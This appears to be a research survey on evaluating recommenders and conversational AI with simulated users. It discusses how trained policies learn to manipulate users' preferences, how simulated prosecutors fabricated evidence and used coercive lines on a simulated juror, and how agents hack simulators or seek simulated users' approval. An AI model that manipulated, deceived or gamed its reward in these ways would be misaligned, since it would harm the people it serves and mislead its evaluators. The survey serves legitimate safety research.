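Finding out whether recommendations caused the growth is harder. Researchers could compare viewers who happened to get an extra sport video with viewers who didn't, but in the example one video adds only 0.2 percentage points to the click rate. By the usual statistical standards, and with one later recommendation per viewer, detecting that difference would take about 800,000 viewers per group. Detecting the 10-point effect of 50 videos would take only about 350 per group. KuaiRand's random videos are scattered among thousands of ordinary ones, so they are better suited to measuring tastes than how recommendations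 change them. Randomly assigning whole weeks of recommendations would be more informative.

Even random data can be unrepresentative. Gao and colleagues started with over 200,000 users and kept only those who had seen at least ten random videos, which favours heavy users. If recommendations make some people use the app less, those people are more likely to be missing from the data.

### How much variation is enough?

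Sattar, Jedra and Dean (2024), in *Learning Linear Dynamics from Bilinear Observations*, study this question for a simple class of users. With a single taste and a single kind of content, their model is:

next taste = A × current taste + B × recommendation + noise

response = C × recommendation × current taste + noise

A is the share of the user's taste that carries over to the next step, B is the effect of a recommendation on taste, and C converts taste into a response. The recommendation appears in both equations because it changes the user's taste and also measures it.

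Suppose C is 1, there is no noise, and the service always makes a recommendation of size 1. A user with A = 0.5 and B = 1 settles at a taste of 2, and so does a user with A = 0.9 and B = 0.2, although recommendations affect the second user only a fifth as much. Once both have settled, their records are identical. If the service then skips one step, the first user's taste falls to 1 and the second's to 1.8, and the difference appears in their records at the next recommendation.

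Sattar and colleagues prove that if recommendations vary randomly, a long enough record from a single user can be used to estimate how they affect the user's later responses. Each time the record's length quadruples, the error halves. The proof assumes that the influence of old recommendations fades, so it doesn't cover interests that grow without limit.

The logs also only partly determine the hidden state. Doubling every taste value and B while halving C leaves all the responses unchanged. When there are several hidden quantities, such as interest in sport and boredom, a model that uses mixtures of them fits the logs equally well. This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of the user's responses, but it is a problem for a manipulation test, which has to show whether a policy changed her preferences or only her mood.

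Dean and Morgenstern's result on recovering a user's initial taste needs the stronger assumption that the researcher already knows the rule by which tastes change. They leave open how to estimate that rule from data.

### Different policies and outside shocks

Most large services have logs from several policies, and these also provide variation. To use them, the researcher has to assume that the users under each policy are otherwise alike. That assumption may fail in KuaiRand, which includes logs from 15 ordinary policies, because each policy served a different setting, such as one screen of the app, and people may use those settings in different moods. Randomly assigning users to policies, as in a standard live experiment, avoids the problem.

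The error can be large when users sort themselves into groups. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (2021) made four comparisons on Twitter between randomised experiments and estimates based on users' own choices. All the estimates were poor, and they had the wrong sign in three of the four comparisons.

Natural experiments use events outside the service's control. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) looked for products that had a sudden jump in visitors while the products recommended beside them had no such jump in visits from other sources. For example, if a novelist appears on television, many more people open the page for her book, and some click through to the book recommended next to it. The extra clicks measure the recommendation's effect, provided the broadcast didn't also make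 people want the second book. Sharma and colleagues estimated that at least 75 per cent of the visits that came through recommendations would probably have happened anyway, for example through search. Their method doesn't measure whether recommendations change people's tastes.

Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, ask when such shocks are enough to reveal a platform's effect on what people consume. In their general model, shocks in two consecutive periods are enough if the platform responds to them, but a shock in only one period is not. Suppose news events affected how much sport people watched last week and this week. Two viewers may then have watched the same amount this week but get different recommendations because they watched different amounts last week. If they behave differently next week, the recommendations must be the reason.

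This reasoning assumes that last week's viewing affects next week's only through this week's viewing and recommendations. That assumption can fail when a taste grows slowly. If last week's matches left one viewer with an interest that this week's viewing doesn't show, the method will wrongly attribute the effect of that interest to the recommendations. Cheng and colleagues suggest adding long-term habits to the description of each week, but a longer history leaves fewer comparable cases. They illustrate this with avocado prices and sales, each divided into high and low. When they matched on sales in the previous period alone, they found both high and low prices after every sales history. When they matched on nine periods, 73 of the 145 histories had no case with a high price.

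### Asking people

Surveys can come closer to measuring taste than clicks do. In a field experiment on the film site MovieLens, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) asked people what they expected of particular films. Being asked about a film also makes people consider it, which helped the researchers show that recommendations increase viewing by more than exposure alone. Recommendations also changed people's beliefs about the films. Similarly, a viewer who clicks on more sport videos might now expect them to be good, without any change in what she enjoys.

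A survey can show change only if it is repeated and the old answers are kept. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) examined six months of logs from a news app whose users state their interests when they join and can revise them later. The available data includes only the current version of each of its 1,583 user profiles. If a profile now lists sport, the data can't show whether the user chose it before or after the app started recommending sport. Even a full history of answers would show only that a taste had changed, not why, so surveys work best when combined with random recommendations.

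### Assuming how people choose

A choice model lets researchers infer tastes from choices, but different tastes can produce the same choices. Suppose a viewer picks sport over documentaries three times out of four. In a logit model, she may have a preference gap of 1.1 and a consistency (β) of 1, or a gap of 0.55 and a β of 2. If she later picks sport nine times out of ten, her preference gap may have doubled, or she may have become twice as consistent. The user model learned in Carroll and colleagues' 2022 experiment avoided this ambiguity only because the researchers supplied the choice model, and RecSim NG's estimates also depend on an assumed rule.

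Most public datasets record what people picked but not what else was on offer. In *Mirroring Users*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to predict real choices in eight domains, including films, books and news. When a dataset didn't record the other options, they built a list from the real choice and between 2 and 12 other items. The models were therefore trained as if people had turned down items they may never have seen.

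In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) had much better data, from about 2 million Netflix users over 35 days. In their model, a title's appeal is how well it matches the viewer's taste, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it prominently. They assume that once the model accounts for what the recommender knew about a viewer, the remaining variation in its recommendations is random, since Netflix deliberately explores a little. If the recommender had other information about the viewer, the model would attribute some of the effect of her taste to the recommendation.

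The model was checked against a randomised experiment in which each of eight groups of about a million users saw more titles from one category and fewer from others. Its predictions of which titles people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with the experiment's results. This is good evidence that the model captures how recommendations change what people watch in the short run.

The model also updates a viewer's taste after everything she watches, but watching a match may either create an interest in sport or reveal one she already had. Economists have struggled with this distinction since James Heckman's work in 1981. Zielnicki and colleagues say they are more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating the two effects, and their experiment doesn't test which one occurs.

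### Two simulators fitted to logs

*Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* simulates new users of YouTube Music. The service asks these users to pick artists they like, and the simulator predicts which artists they will pick and when they will stop. The simulator bases a user's hidden taste on the artists they listened to most in the weeks after signing up.

The researchers trained the simulator on logs from an existing policy, then tested it on a new policy that favoured artists the user was likely to pick. The table shows the change from the existing policy.

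| Test | Users | Artists picked | Artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% | −1.02% |
| Live experiment | about 134,000 | −0.76% | −1.25% |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% | −0.78% |

The simulation came closer to the launch results than the live experiment did, though the live estimates had wide margins of error. The increase in artists picked could be due to chance, both in the simulation and after launch. The simulator also ranked three versions of another policy, correctly by artists picked but incorrectly by artists shown. The differences between versions were smaller than the margins of error, so neither ranking is strong evidence.

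The researchers expect such predictions to be useful when the training data is varied and the new policy isn't radically different from the old ones. Their simulated users also have fixed musical tastes during a single sign-up session, so the test can't validate a model of how tastes change over months. The recommender also partly shaped the hidden tastes, because it influenced what people listened to after signing up. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that searches and exploration weaken the effect over time.

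PsyBer-Agent does model changes over time. The three hidden states that Zhang and colleagues track are cognitive reserve, emotional satisfaction and self-congruence (how well the content fits the user's self-image), each between 0 and 1. The last two follow the same rule:

new state = old state + 0.35 × (target − old state)

The target depends on the item the user has just consumed. Cognitive reserve rises when an item's attractiveness exceeds the fatigue it causes, and falls otherwise. The researchers chose these rules themselves, drawing on psychological research. The logs help determine what a simulated user does in a given state, but not how that state changes.

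Zhang and colleagues check the simulated user's hidden states by replaying a real person's clicks through the simulation's rules and comparing the two sets of states. This can't reveal a mistake in the rules. If the rules wrongly imply that five similar videos tire someone who is in fact enjoying them more and more, the replay and the simulation will match because both will show a tired user.

The behavioural checks are more independent. With the same recommender, 500 simulated users clicked 29.6 per cent of the time and 500 people clicked 30.0 per cent of the time. In a separate test on logged film choices, PsyBer-Agent predicted 27.5 per cent of decisions correctly, compared with 25.4 per cent for the best of four other simulators. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish psychological validity or show that the simulator can predict which recommender would perform best in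 a live experiment.

### What a good fit shows

A model that predicts the next click well has captured how people behave under the policies that produced the log. All three explanations of the sport viewer's clicks predict them perfectly for the first three weeks, so accuracy can't show which explanation describes her tastes. Testing the model on a new policy is more informative, as long as the explanations predict different clicks under that policy. Their predictions would differ if the policy doubled the amount of sport, but probably not if it only slightly changed the order of the videos.

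Even a randomised experiment is informative only about the range it covers. Suppose a service randomly assigns viewers between 0 and 50 sport videos a week and finds that each video adds 0.2 points to the click rate. One user model extends this trend, so 150 videos add 30 points. In another, videos beyond the first 50 add nothing, so 150 videos add only 10 points. Both models fit the experiment equally well, but their predictions differ for a policy that shows people far more than 50 sport videos a week. In the linear model of Sattar and colleagues, the bound on the prediction error likewise grows as new recommendations become less like the logged ones.

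A long-horizon policy may well go beyond that range by showing people one kind of content for an unusually long time. The service could extend the experiment to 150 videos a week, but doing so with gambling or extremist content would be unethical. It could instead use a harmless interest, such as a style of music, but would then have to assume that more dangerous tastes change in the same way.

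## How much do the findings depend on the assumed user?

In their 2022 experiment, Carroll and colleagues made users with one taste unusually predictable, and a long-horizon recommender moved users towards that taste. They list as limitations that they chose the set-up "such that an RL system would act on its incentives" to manipulate preferences, and that not all real settings will have this property.

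The finding therefore shows that, for at least one kind of user, an ordinary learning algorithm will learn to change the user because doing so increases its reward. This is enough to refute a general claim, such as that a recommender rewarded only for engagement will never learn to change its users. It was also enough for Carroll and colleagues, who needed a policy that causes unwanted shifts to test a method for detecting such shifts. But the result doesn't show how common such users are, or which of the assumptions it depends on.

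To find out how much the findings depend on the assumed user, researchers have to change the assumptions and repeat the test, which is called sensitivity analysis. A natural first step would be to make users equally predictable whatever their tastes, so that no taste leads to more engagement than another. If the policy still shifted users toward the same tastes as before, researchers would have to look for another explanation.

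### Changing the numbers

In the two-taste example, a formula can replace the repeated training. Pushing a user towards taste B is better than serving taste A when p, the chance that a push succeeds, is above (1 − g) / (g(k − 1)). Here g is the discount, and k is the reward per step from a B-user, compared with 1 from an A-user. The thresholds are:

| Value of a B-user (k) | g = 0.8 | g = 0.9 | g = 0.99 |
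|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 1.2 | Never pays | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| 1.1 | Never pays | Never pays | 0.10 |

At g = 0.9, if B-users are worth twice as much as A-users, pushing earns more reward than not pushing if more than one push in nine succeeds. If B-users are worth only a fifth more, over half of the pushes have to succeed. If they are worth a tenth more, pushing earns less even if the first push always works, because it gives up a reward of 1 and the later gains add up to only 0.9. A researcher who tried only k = 2 could therefore report a manipulation incentive, while one who tried only k = 1.1 would report none, and both would be right about their own simulated users.

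People also differ in how easily they change. Suppose k is 2, g is 0.9, and each push on a malleable user succeeds half the time, while everyone else is immovable. The policy has no advance information about which group a user belongs to, but it receives immediate feedback on whether the user has switched. Serving is worth 10 per user. Pushing a malleable user until they switch is worth 16.4, and pushing an immovable one forever is worth nothing. Pushing every user until they switch is therefore better than serving everyone only if more than 61 per cent of users are malleable.

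A policy can do better by pushing each user once and going back to serving those who don't switch. This is worthwhile if more than 22 per cent of users are malleable. When half are malleable, the best plan is to push twice and then give up, which is worth 11.6 per user, compared with 8.2 for pushing indefinitely. When users differ, a policy therefore does better by targeting the malleable ones, even if it has to find them by trial and error.

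A simulator whose users are all alike can hide the value of targeting, as an earlier example showed. It can also exaggerate how many people a policy changes. If a quarter of real people are malleable, and a push changes a malleable person half the time, the first push succeeds with one person in eight. If every simulated user instead has a one-in-eight chance of yielding to each push, the simulator correctly shows that the first push is worthwhile. But in the simulator a failed push doesn't make the next one less likely to work, so the best policy keeps pushing until everyone has switched. With real people, a failed push makes it more likely that the person is immovable, so the best policy stops after one attempt, having changed an eighth of them.

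### The same recommender, different users

Several studies have changed the simulated users while keeping the recommender the same. Some of this work began with conflicting findings about YouTube. In audits, automated accounts that blindly followed recommendations reached increasingly extreme videos, but studies of real viewers' browsing found that recommendations were not the main route to them. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, show that the same recommender can produce both results.

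One study simulated a video service with 600 users, ranging from far left to far right, and 600 videos. The service recommended videos that similar users had watched. An eighth of the videos were far-right, and these appealed to few users. In the first simulation, users chose videos at random from the recommendations. Wherever they started, the service offered them more and more extreme videos. For users who started with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13 to 17 per cent over 20 steps.

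In the second simulation, users started with a video on their favourite topic and picked each video with probability proportional to its appeal. Users who started in the centre now rarely saw extreme videos. No group chose extreme videos more often than it would have from the whole catalogue without a recommender, so by this standard the recommender reduced consumption of extreme videos.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an "existence proof" and did not test other parameter values. They also point out that the effect comes from how few people like the content, so it could also apply to videos about Japanese carpentry. Their simulated users have fixed tastes, so a centrist can't come to like extreme videos by watching them. The second simulation therefore corrects one unrealistic assumption of the audits but can't test whether recommendations radicalise people.

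Simulated users without preferences can still be useful for other questions. Yao and colleagues chose to build some because they considered modeling realistic users at least as hard as building a good recommender. If a user has no preferences, any trend in what they receive must come from the recommender. One simulated user always takes the top recommendation, and another picks at random. Others strongly seek or avoid popular items.

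In a test on a large production recommender, simulated users who picked at random got a first recommendation that was on average 34 percentile points more popular than the random item they had started from. Over the next 50 steps, popularity fell slightly on average, but it rose for 41 per cent of these users. Over those steps, popularity also tended to fall for users who sought popular items and rise for those who avoided them. Whether the recommender pushes people towards popular content therefore depends on both the user and the step.

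Yao and colleagues argue that it would be worth knowing if a food recommender encouraged even a few susceptible people to skip meals for dessert. They do not claim that such users are typical. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues object to using unrealistic users for a different purpose, which is estimating how widespread an effect is.

Most simulators give every user the same choice model. This matters for manipulation because the choice model determines how much reward the system gets from a user's tastes. In the two-taste example, k could be the ratio of B-users' clicks to A-users' clicks, so a different choice model would change k even if tastes changed in the same way. Hazrati and Ricci, in *Learning Choice Models for Simulating Users’ Interactions with Recommender Systems*, observe that nobody had shown that the usual choice models produce choices close to real ones. They found that one model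 best predicted individual choices and a different one best reproduced the overall distribution.

In *From Monolith to Mosaic*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) used five recommenders to compare 14 choice models with two years of film ratings by 2,461 people. With one common recommender, the leading model came closest to the genres a person had watched for only 26 per cent of people. Another model picked a film the person had watched that month more often than any other model did, but its genre match was the worst for 43 per cent of people.

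Ungruh and colleagues then gave each user the choice model that had suited them best under that recommender. This improved the average genre match for three of the four other recommenders, but by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even this gain is probably overstated, because they had selected each user's model using the same two years of ratings. Their results are stronger evidence that a single choice model fits many people badly than that mixing simple models solves the problem.

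### Conflicts that come from the measure

When two simulations disagree, the cause may be something other than the difference between their users. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. In the main case, they retrained each recommender at every step on choices that its own recommendations had influenced.

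Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the user rated most similar by the recommender, and measured the overlap in the items the two had consumed. For example, if two people have each watched ten films and four are the same, they have watched 16 different films between them, so the overlap is 4 out of 16, or 0.25. With repeated retraining, every recommender except a random one produced more overlap than an ideal recommender based on everyone's true tastes. They concluded that the feedback loop makes people's behaviour more alike than is good for them.

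Lucherini and colleagues rebuilt the simulation and got qualitatively similar results. But Winecoff and colleagues report that an early version of the rebuilt simulation paired users by their true tastes instead, a difference of one line of code among hundreds. In that version, two of the recommenders made users' behaviour less alike than the ideal recommender did.

A likely reason is that an ideal recommender leads people with the same tastes to the same items, while an imperfect one leads them to different items. Pairing users by the recommender's own estimates instead selects people it treats alike, whether or not their tastes are similar. Both measures are reasonable, and both used the same simulated people.

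*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) seems to contradict Chaney and colleagues, and it assumes different users. They don't know how good the items are, so they rely on beliefs that change with what they consume, and some are more averse to risk than others. Without recommendations, they narrow their own consumption over time, and recommendations counteract this by giving them information.

Winecoff and colleagues point out that this result is about variety within one person's consumption, whereas Chaney and colleagues compared people with each other. The 2019 paper also measured the overlap between people and, like Chaney and colleagues, found that recommendations increased it, even though the two studies assumed different users. The studies differ in so many other details that Winecoff and colleagues see no way to tell which assumptions account for the rest of the results.

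*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) finds that, in simulation, recommendations based on past consumption made people more alike but hardly affected how varied each person's consumption was. It defines the strength of a filter bubble as the variance between people divided by the variance within each person's consumption. If the variance between people falls from 4 to 1 while the variance within each person's consumption stays at 2, the ratio drops from 2 to 0.5. The filter bubble has then weakened by this definition, although nobody is consuming a wider range of things.

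*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) finds that variety within each person's consumption does fall over time, under every recommender it tested. Comparing users only at the end of the simulation can hide this decline. Users who follow recommendations more often may have more varied consumption at that point, but only because they started with more variety, and their variety is falling too. *Analysing Recommender Systems Impact on Users’ Choices*, by Hazrati, Elahi and Ricci, also contradicts earlier findings, in this case that recommenders concentrate people's choices on fewer items.

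Two manipulation tests may disagree even if they assume identical users, because scoring by initial, natural or final preferences can favour different policies.

### Should simulations meet the standards of experiments?

Winecoff and colleagues argue that many simulation studies are effectively experiments, because the researcher changes one thing, such as the recommender, and measures the effect on another, such as how alike users become. They therefore want researchers to adopt the standards of experimental science, including shared definitions, measures that capture the intended concept, and methods that others can repeat. They think much of the existing work doesn't meet these standards.

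They describe spending months on trial and error to reproduce two studies, even though both had published detailed methods. Lucherini and colleagues surveyed 15 simulation studies and found that 12 used independently developed software and that the studies shared very few measures. Winecoff and colleagues propose standard implementations, open code and a core set of measures that most studies would report.

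Experimenters also commonly state a hypothesis before testing it, as Carroll and colleagues did in 2022. They predicted that their scores would identify unwanted preference shifts and that training against those shifts would reduce them. They judged the first prediction partly by whether the scores agreed with plots in which some shifts looked undesirable. But both predictions were about the scores, and were tested on users whose manipulation was known to benefit the policy. They could also have tested the explanation for the manipulation by predicting that the policy would not manipulate anyone when all users were equally predictable.

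The usual defence of simple simulations is that they isolate a mechanism. Adomavicius, Jannach and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding Longitudinal Dynamics of Recommender Systems with Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation* that field experiments can't always control for things like people's own strategies for choosing, whereas a simulation can specify individual behaviour exactly and vary one factor at a time. They cite, for example, simulations in which users who relied too heavily on recommendations made the system less accurate over time.

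Winecoff and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that adding realistic detail can obscure what caused an experiment's result. The disagreement is therefore more about what researchers may conclude from simple models than about whether such models are acceptable. Chaney and colleagues say that their findings have implications for any live recommendation platform. Yet their simulated users already know, on average, 98 per cent of an item's value to them before choosing it. A recommender can therefore tell them little, which may be one reason why the extra similarity brought them no benefit. The paper reports in a footnote that the results held under other assumptions about how an item's position in the list affects choice, but it doesn't report a similar check for the 98 per cent figure.

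### Finding where manipulation appears

*Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) recommends studying simulated people under "a range of plausible and extreme conditions". A parameter sweep does this by repeating the test with many combinations of values and reporting where the policy begins to change users. The table of thresholds for the two-taste example is a small sweep, and it is more useful than a single result because anyone who measures k and p on a real service can use it to check whether the incentive exists there.

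The boundaries of the region are more informative than its size. At g = 0.9, if p ranges evenly from 0 to 1 and k from 1 to 2, the system gains by pushing in 64 per cent of the combinations. If k goes only up to 1.5, the share falls to 44 per cent. A result such as "manipulation appeared in most settings" may therefore reflect little more than the range of values the researchers chose.

Sweeps take a lot of computation when each point requires training a policy. Five values for each of six parameters give 15,625 combinations, so researchers will usually have to sample them or concentrate on the parameters that seem most important. Training can also miss incentives near the boundary. With k = 2 and g = 0.9, pushing users who yield 12 per cent of the time has a value of 10.4, compared with 10 for serving, and a learning algorithm might easily miss such a small difference. Where researchers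 can calculate the best policy, they should report both where it manipulates and where the trained policy did.

A sweep also keeps the form of the user model fixed. In the original example, pushing was worth 12.9 if one push in five succeeded and users switched permanently. If users who had switched instead had a 10 per cent chance of returning to taste A after each step, pushing would be worth at most 9.8, so serving them would be better. The original model has no parameter for switching back, so no sweep of that model could have revealed the reversal.

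Researchers can guard against depending on one assumed user by testing rival rules for how tastes change, as Curmei and colleagues did with their three psychological rules. A test that used only their hedonic-adaptation users, who always return to their baseline, would suggest that lasting manipulation is impossible. If a policy manipulates users under one rule but not another, researchers know which psychological question to answer with real people.

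Testing with a worst-case user can sometimes rule out a problem without precise measurements. In the two-taste example, the most malleable user switches at the first push. At k = 2 and g = 0.9, the system gains by pushing this user, but that is weak evidence of danger because real people may be far less malleable. At k = 1.1, the system doesn't gain by pushing even this user, so it can't gain by pushing anyone less malleable.

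This reasoning works only if the incentive grows steadily with the trait in question. It does for malleability here, but may not elsewhere. Moderately stubborn persuadees can reward deception more than very agreeable ones do, so a test of persuasion should include them as well as the extremes.

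## Do trained policies exploit the simulator instead of human weaknesses?

A simulated user that is accurate on average can still make a test misleading, because training favours the cases where it is wrong. Suppose a persuader can try 1,000 phrasings of an argument, each of which would persuade 10 per cent of real people. The simulated user also yields 10 per cent of the time on average, but its rate for each phrasing is off by a random error with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The best of the 1,000 phrasings will then work on it about 20 per cent of the time. Training selects that phrasing, so the measured success rate doubles, even though the phrasing still persuades only 10 per cent of real people.

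A policy that earns reward from a simulator artifact is hacking the simulator. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes a common case, in which simulated users agree with a model's errors and the model learns to seek their approval instead of completing the task.

The courtroom experiment by Wei and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell an artifact of the simulator from a human weakness. The trained prosecutors invented evidence. This probably works on people too, since the chatbot in the study by Costello and colleagues promoted conspiracy theories much more effectively when it did not have to be accurate. The prosecutors also began to use lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". The simulated juror has to report its belief as a number after every argument, so this line resembles an instruction for filling in the answer. A real juror reports no number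 and would probably find the line odd. Wei and colleagues class it as coercion but did not test it on people.

Other tactics might influence only the model that scores the conversation, not a person or the simulated user. In the house-viewing task of Abdulhai and colleagues, a separate language model estimates what the buyer believes. If a seller wrote "now that you know there is a garage", the model might raise its estimate even if the buyer had ignored the remark. The ODYSSIM team observed this kind of problem when their simulator learned to say in its dialogue that a relationship deserved a perfect score. In the courtroom, the same model serves as juror and auditor, so if it fails to recognise a fabrication as juror, it may also miss it as auditor.

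### Success with only one customer

The clearest experiment on simulator hacking comes from customer service. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to handle requests such as booking a business trip, with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. The reward depended on whether the agent brought a database closer to the correct final state, so flattering the customer could not raise the reward by itself.

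They trained the agent twice, changing only the customer's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses words. At 0.1 the customer is highly predictable, while at 1.0 its replies vary much more. The agent with the predictable customer earned more reward in training and earned it sooner.

Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents on τ²-bench, a newer version of the τ-bench customer-service tasks. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, the low-temperature agent kept its high score throughout training. With GPT-4.1, which is from a different model family, its score on shopping tasks peaked around steps 600 to 700 and then fell sharply. The agent trained at temperature 1.0 held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the low-temperature agent. Neither the training reward nor the tests with the original customer revealed the problem.

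Success fell with another simulated customer, not with people, since none took part. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned wordings that drew extra hints out of DeepSeek-V3.2. But the scores would look much the same if the agent had lost the ability to deal with customers who express themselves differently. That would be overfitting without exploitation, though it would make the training reward just as unreliable.

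The same doubt applies to the paper's main result. After the full training programme, the 32-billion-parameter model succeeded on 79.5 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, up from 40.7 per cent. Zeng and colleagues measured both figures with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, the same model the agent had trained with, although during training it ran at temperature 1.0. They regard a higher temperature as only a first step, and recommend training with several different models, varied personalities and users who interrupt.

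*EAU* describes a different remedy, repairing the simulator during training. A coding agent reads the logs and rewrites the simulated user's rules when, for example, the user gives away an answer that the policy should have had to ask for. Part of the time, a user with fixed rules replaces the language model. On one benchmark, this raised successful task completion by up to 36.7 per cent over earlier methods. In a manipulation test, such repairs could remove what is being studied, because the coding agent might treat a gullible user whom the policy has learned to deceive as a defect.

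### Which simulators produce assistants that people prefer?

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested their trained models on people. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model told to play a person. Another was the same model fine-tuned on real people's messages to ChatGPT from the WildChat collection. Two other language models scored each conversation, and the reward was their average score.

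The table shows how the assistants scored, out of 100, with each simulated user:

| Assistant | Tested with the role-playing user | Tested with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 |

Next, 283 people wrote blog posts, creative pieces or personal statements with two of the assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user to the untrained one 50.6 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the untrained one 58.1 per cent of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing user 57.3 per cent of the time.

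The assistant trained with the role-playing user gained 20 points with that user and 12 with one it had not trained with, but had no detectable advantage with people. Testing on an unfamiliar simulator therefore revealed only part of the problem. One likely reason is that the scores in the table are the training reward, so the assistant could benefit from anything the two scoring models rated highly, whoever played the user. When Suh and colleagues ran a benchmark of real conversations scored by three different models, the same assistant beat the untrained one only 55.4 per cent of the time.

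Using a stronger language model to play the user brought no significant improvement, but enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters did help. On the benchmark, the win rate of the assistant trained with it over the untrained assistant rose from 67.9 to 75.0 per cent. This suggests that the role-playing user lacked human data rather than ability. However, the only role-playing set-up tested with people was the simplest one. Versions with real opening messages or varied personalities produced assistants that did better on the benchmark, though still not as well as those trained with the fine-tuned simulator. The study also rewarded assistants for good answers, so it doesn't show whether manipulative tactics carry over to people in the same way.

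### Nine simulators can agree and still be wrong

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested trained agents on a much larger panel of simulated users. They built a 9-billion-parameter simulator, also called MIMESIS, from human conversations, including some in which people had reported their private reasons and reactions. They also trained it to show 13 awkward habits, such as gradually changing its requirements or not answering a question properly. They then trained one agent with MIMESIS as the user and another with GPT-5.5 as the user.

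The panel had nine simulated users that neither agent had encountered before. Five were general models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and four were purpose-built simulators. Over eight types of task, the agent trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.54 and the one trained with GPT-5.5 averaged 26.10. The MIMESIS-trained agent scored higher with all nine users, by 1.46 to 4.55 points. Its average rose to 31.09 with another method, which turns the simulated user's private thoughts into coaching notes during training.

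If the nine users were independent and the agents equally good, the same agent would come out ahead with all nine only once in 512 trials. But another result from the same paper shows that the users aren't independent. A GPT-5.5 agent, with no further training, completed 63.6 per cent of τ-bench tasks with real people as customers. With three leading language models as customers, it completed between 82.4 and 84.4 per cent. These three rates were within two points of each other, and all were about 20 points too high.

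Language models learn from much of the same text, and most then go through similar training as helpful assistants, so they are likely to share errors. Adding more of them to a panel makes the result look more certain without making it more accurate. Phan and colleagues did not test their trained agents on people, so we don't know whether the advantage of three to five points would hold with people. The persuader in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* also worked on persuadee models that it hadn't trained with, so its tactics don't depend on a single model, but they might still work only on language models.

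Choosing a simulator by its published rating is not a reliable way to avoid this problem. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged simulated users in ten ways and checked whether four existing sets of ratings detected the damage. The best two detected six kinds and the worst detected none. All four missed favouritism, in which the simulated user was told to excuse one agent's errors and accept its imperfect work, even though this changed the agents' ranking. When every simulated user in a group approved broken work, even the best measure in one set rated that group above normal users about 99 per cent of the time.

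A new set of ratings by the same researchers detected all ten. But when only a tenth of the relevant conversations involved favouritism, it was barely better than chance at telling damaged groups from sound ones. It also needs a trusted ranking of the agents, which here came from real users' reactions. MIMESIS scored lowest of six simulators on these ratings, with 51 out of 100, and a simulator by Zhou and colleagues scored highest, with 70. Phan and colleagues had found MIMESIS better than leading language models on four other benchmarks. The new ratings involve different work, such as building games and web apps, so both results may be right.

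The researchers added the favouritism themselves, so the experiment does not show that ordinary simulated users have favourites. But simulated users do have trouble telling good work from bad. In one undamaged example, a simulated user asked two agents for a YouTube channel package with a logo and banner. One agent delivered the image files and the other supplied only text to paste into an image generator, but the simulated user called both packages "perfect".

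### An easier source of reward

A simulator artifact can cause a false alarm about manipulation, as it would if most of the simulated juror's change of mind came from the line about updating beliefs. It can also hide a real incentive to manipulate, because the policy can get reward easily without manipulating anyone.

In the two-taste example, serving a user was worth 10, and pushing them towards the more profitable taste was worth 12.9. Suppose the simulated user also clicks eagerly on blank videos, which give a reward of 1.5 per step and don't affect anyone's taste. Showing blank videos forever is then worth 15. The trained policy will do that and leave the user's taste alone, so the test will detect no manipulation. Real people don't click on blank videos, so pushing them would still earn the most reward. Any such quirk worth more than about 1.29 per step would hide the incentive to manipulate.

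Simulated users can also fail to react to things that matter to people. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replayed 89 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents, with one agent told to repeat the actions that the real programmer had objected to and another told to avoid them. With the researchers' own simulated programmer, the agent told to avoid those actions did better in 66.3 per cent of comparisons. With three other simulators, it did better in only 51 to 56 per cent, which could be due to chance. Training a policy with one of those three would do little to discourage actions that annoy people.

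Some tactics work on people but not on a particular simulator. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model persuaded people in ways that had not worked on a rational bot. People may be easier to persuade, since human persuaders also did better with people than with the bot. People may also volunteer what they care about, so the persuader doesn't have to work it out. A test that used only the bot would have underestimated what o3 could do.

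### Checking a manipulation finding

If a trained policy seems to manipulate its simulated users, changing one part of the test at a time helps to show where the gain comes from:

| Source of the gain | With an unrelated simulator | With a different scoring model | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human weakness | Remains if the simulator has the weakness | Remains | Remains |
| A quirk of one simulator | Disappears | Remains | Disappears |
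| A quirk common to language models | Usually remains | Remains | Disappears |
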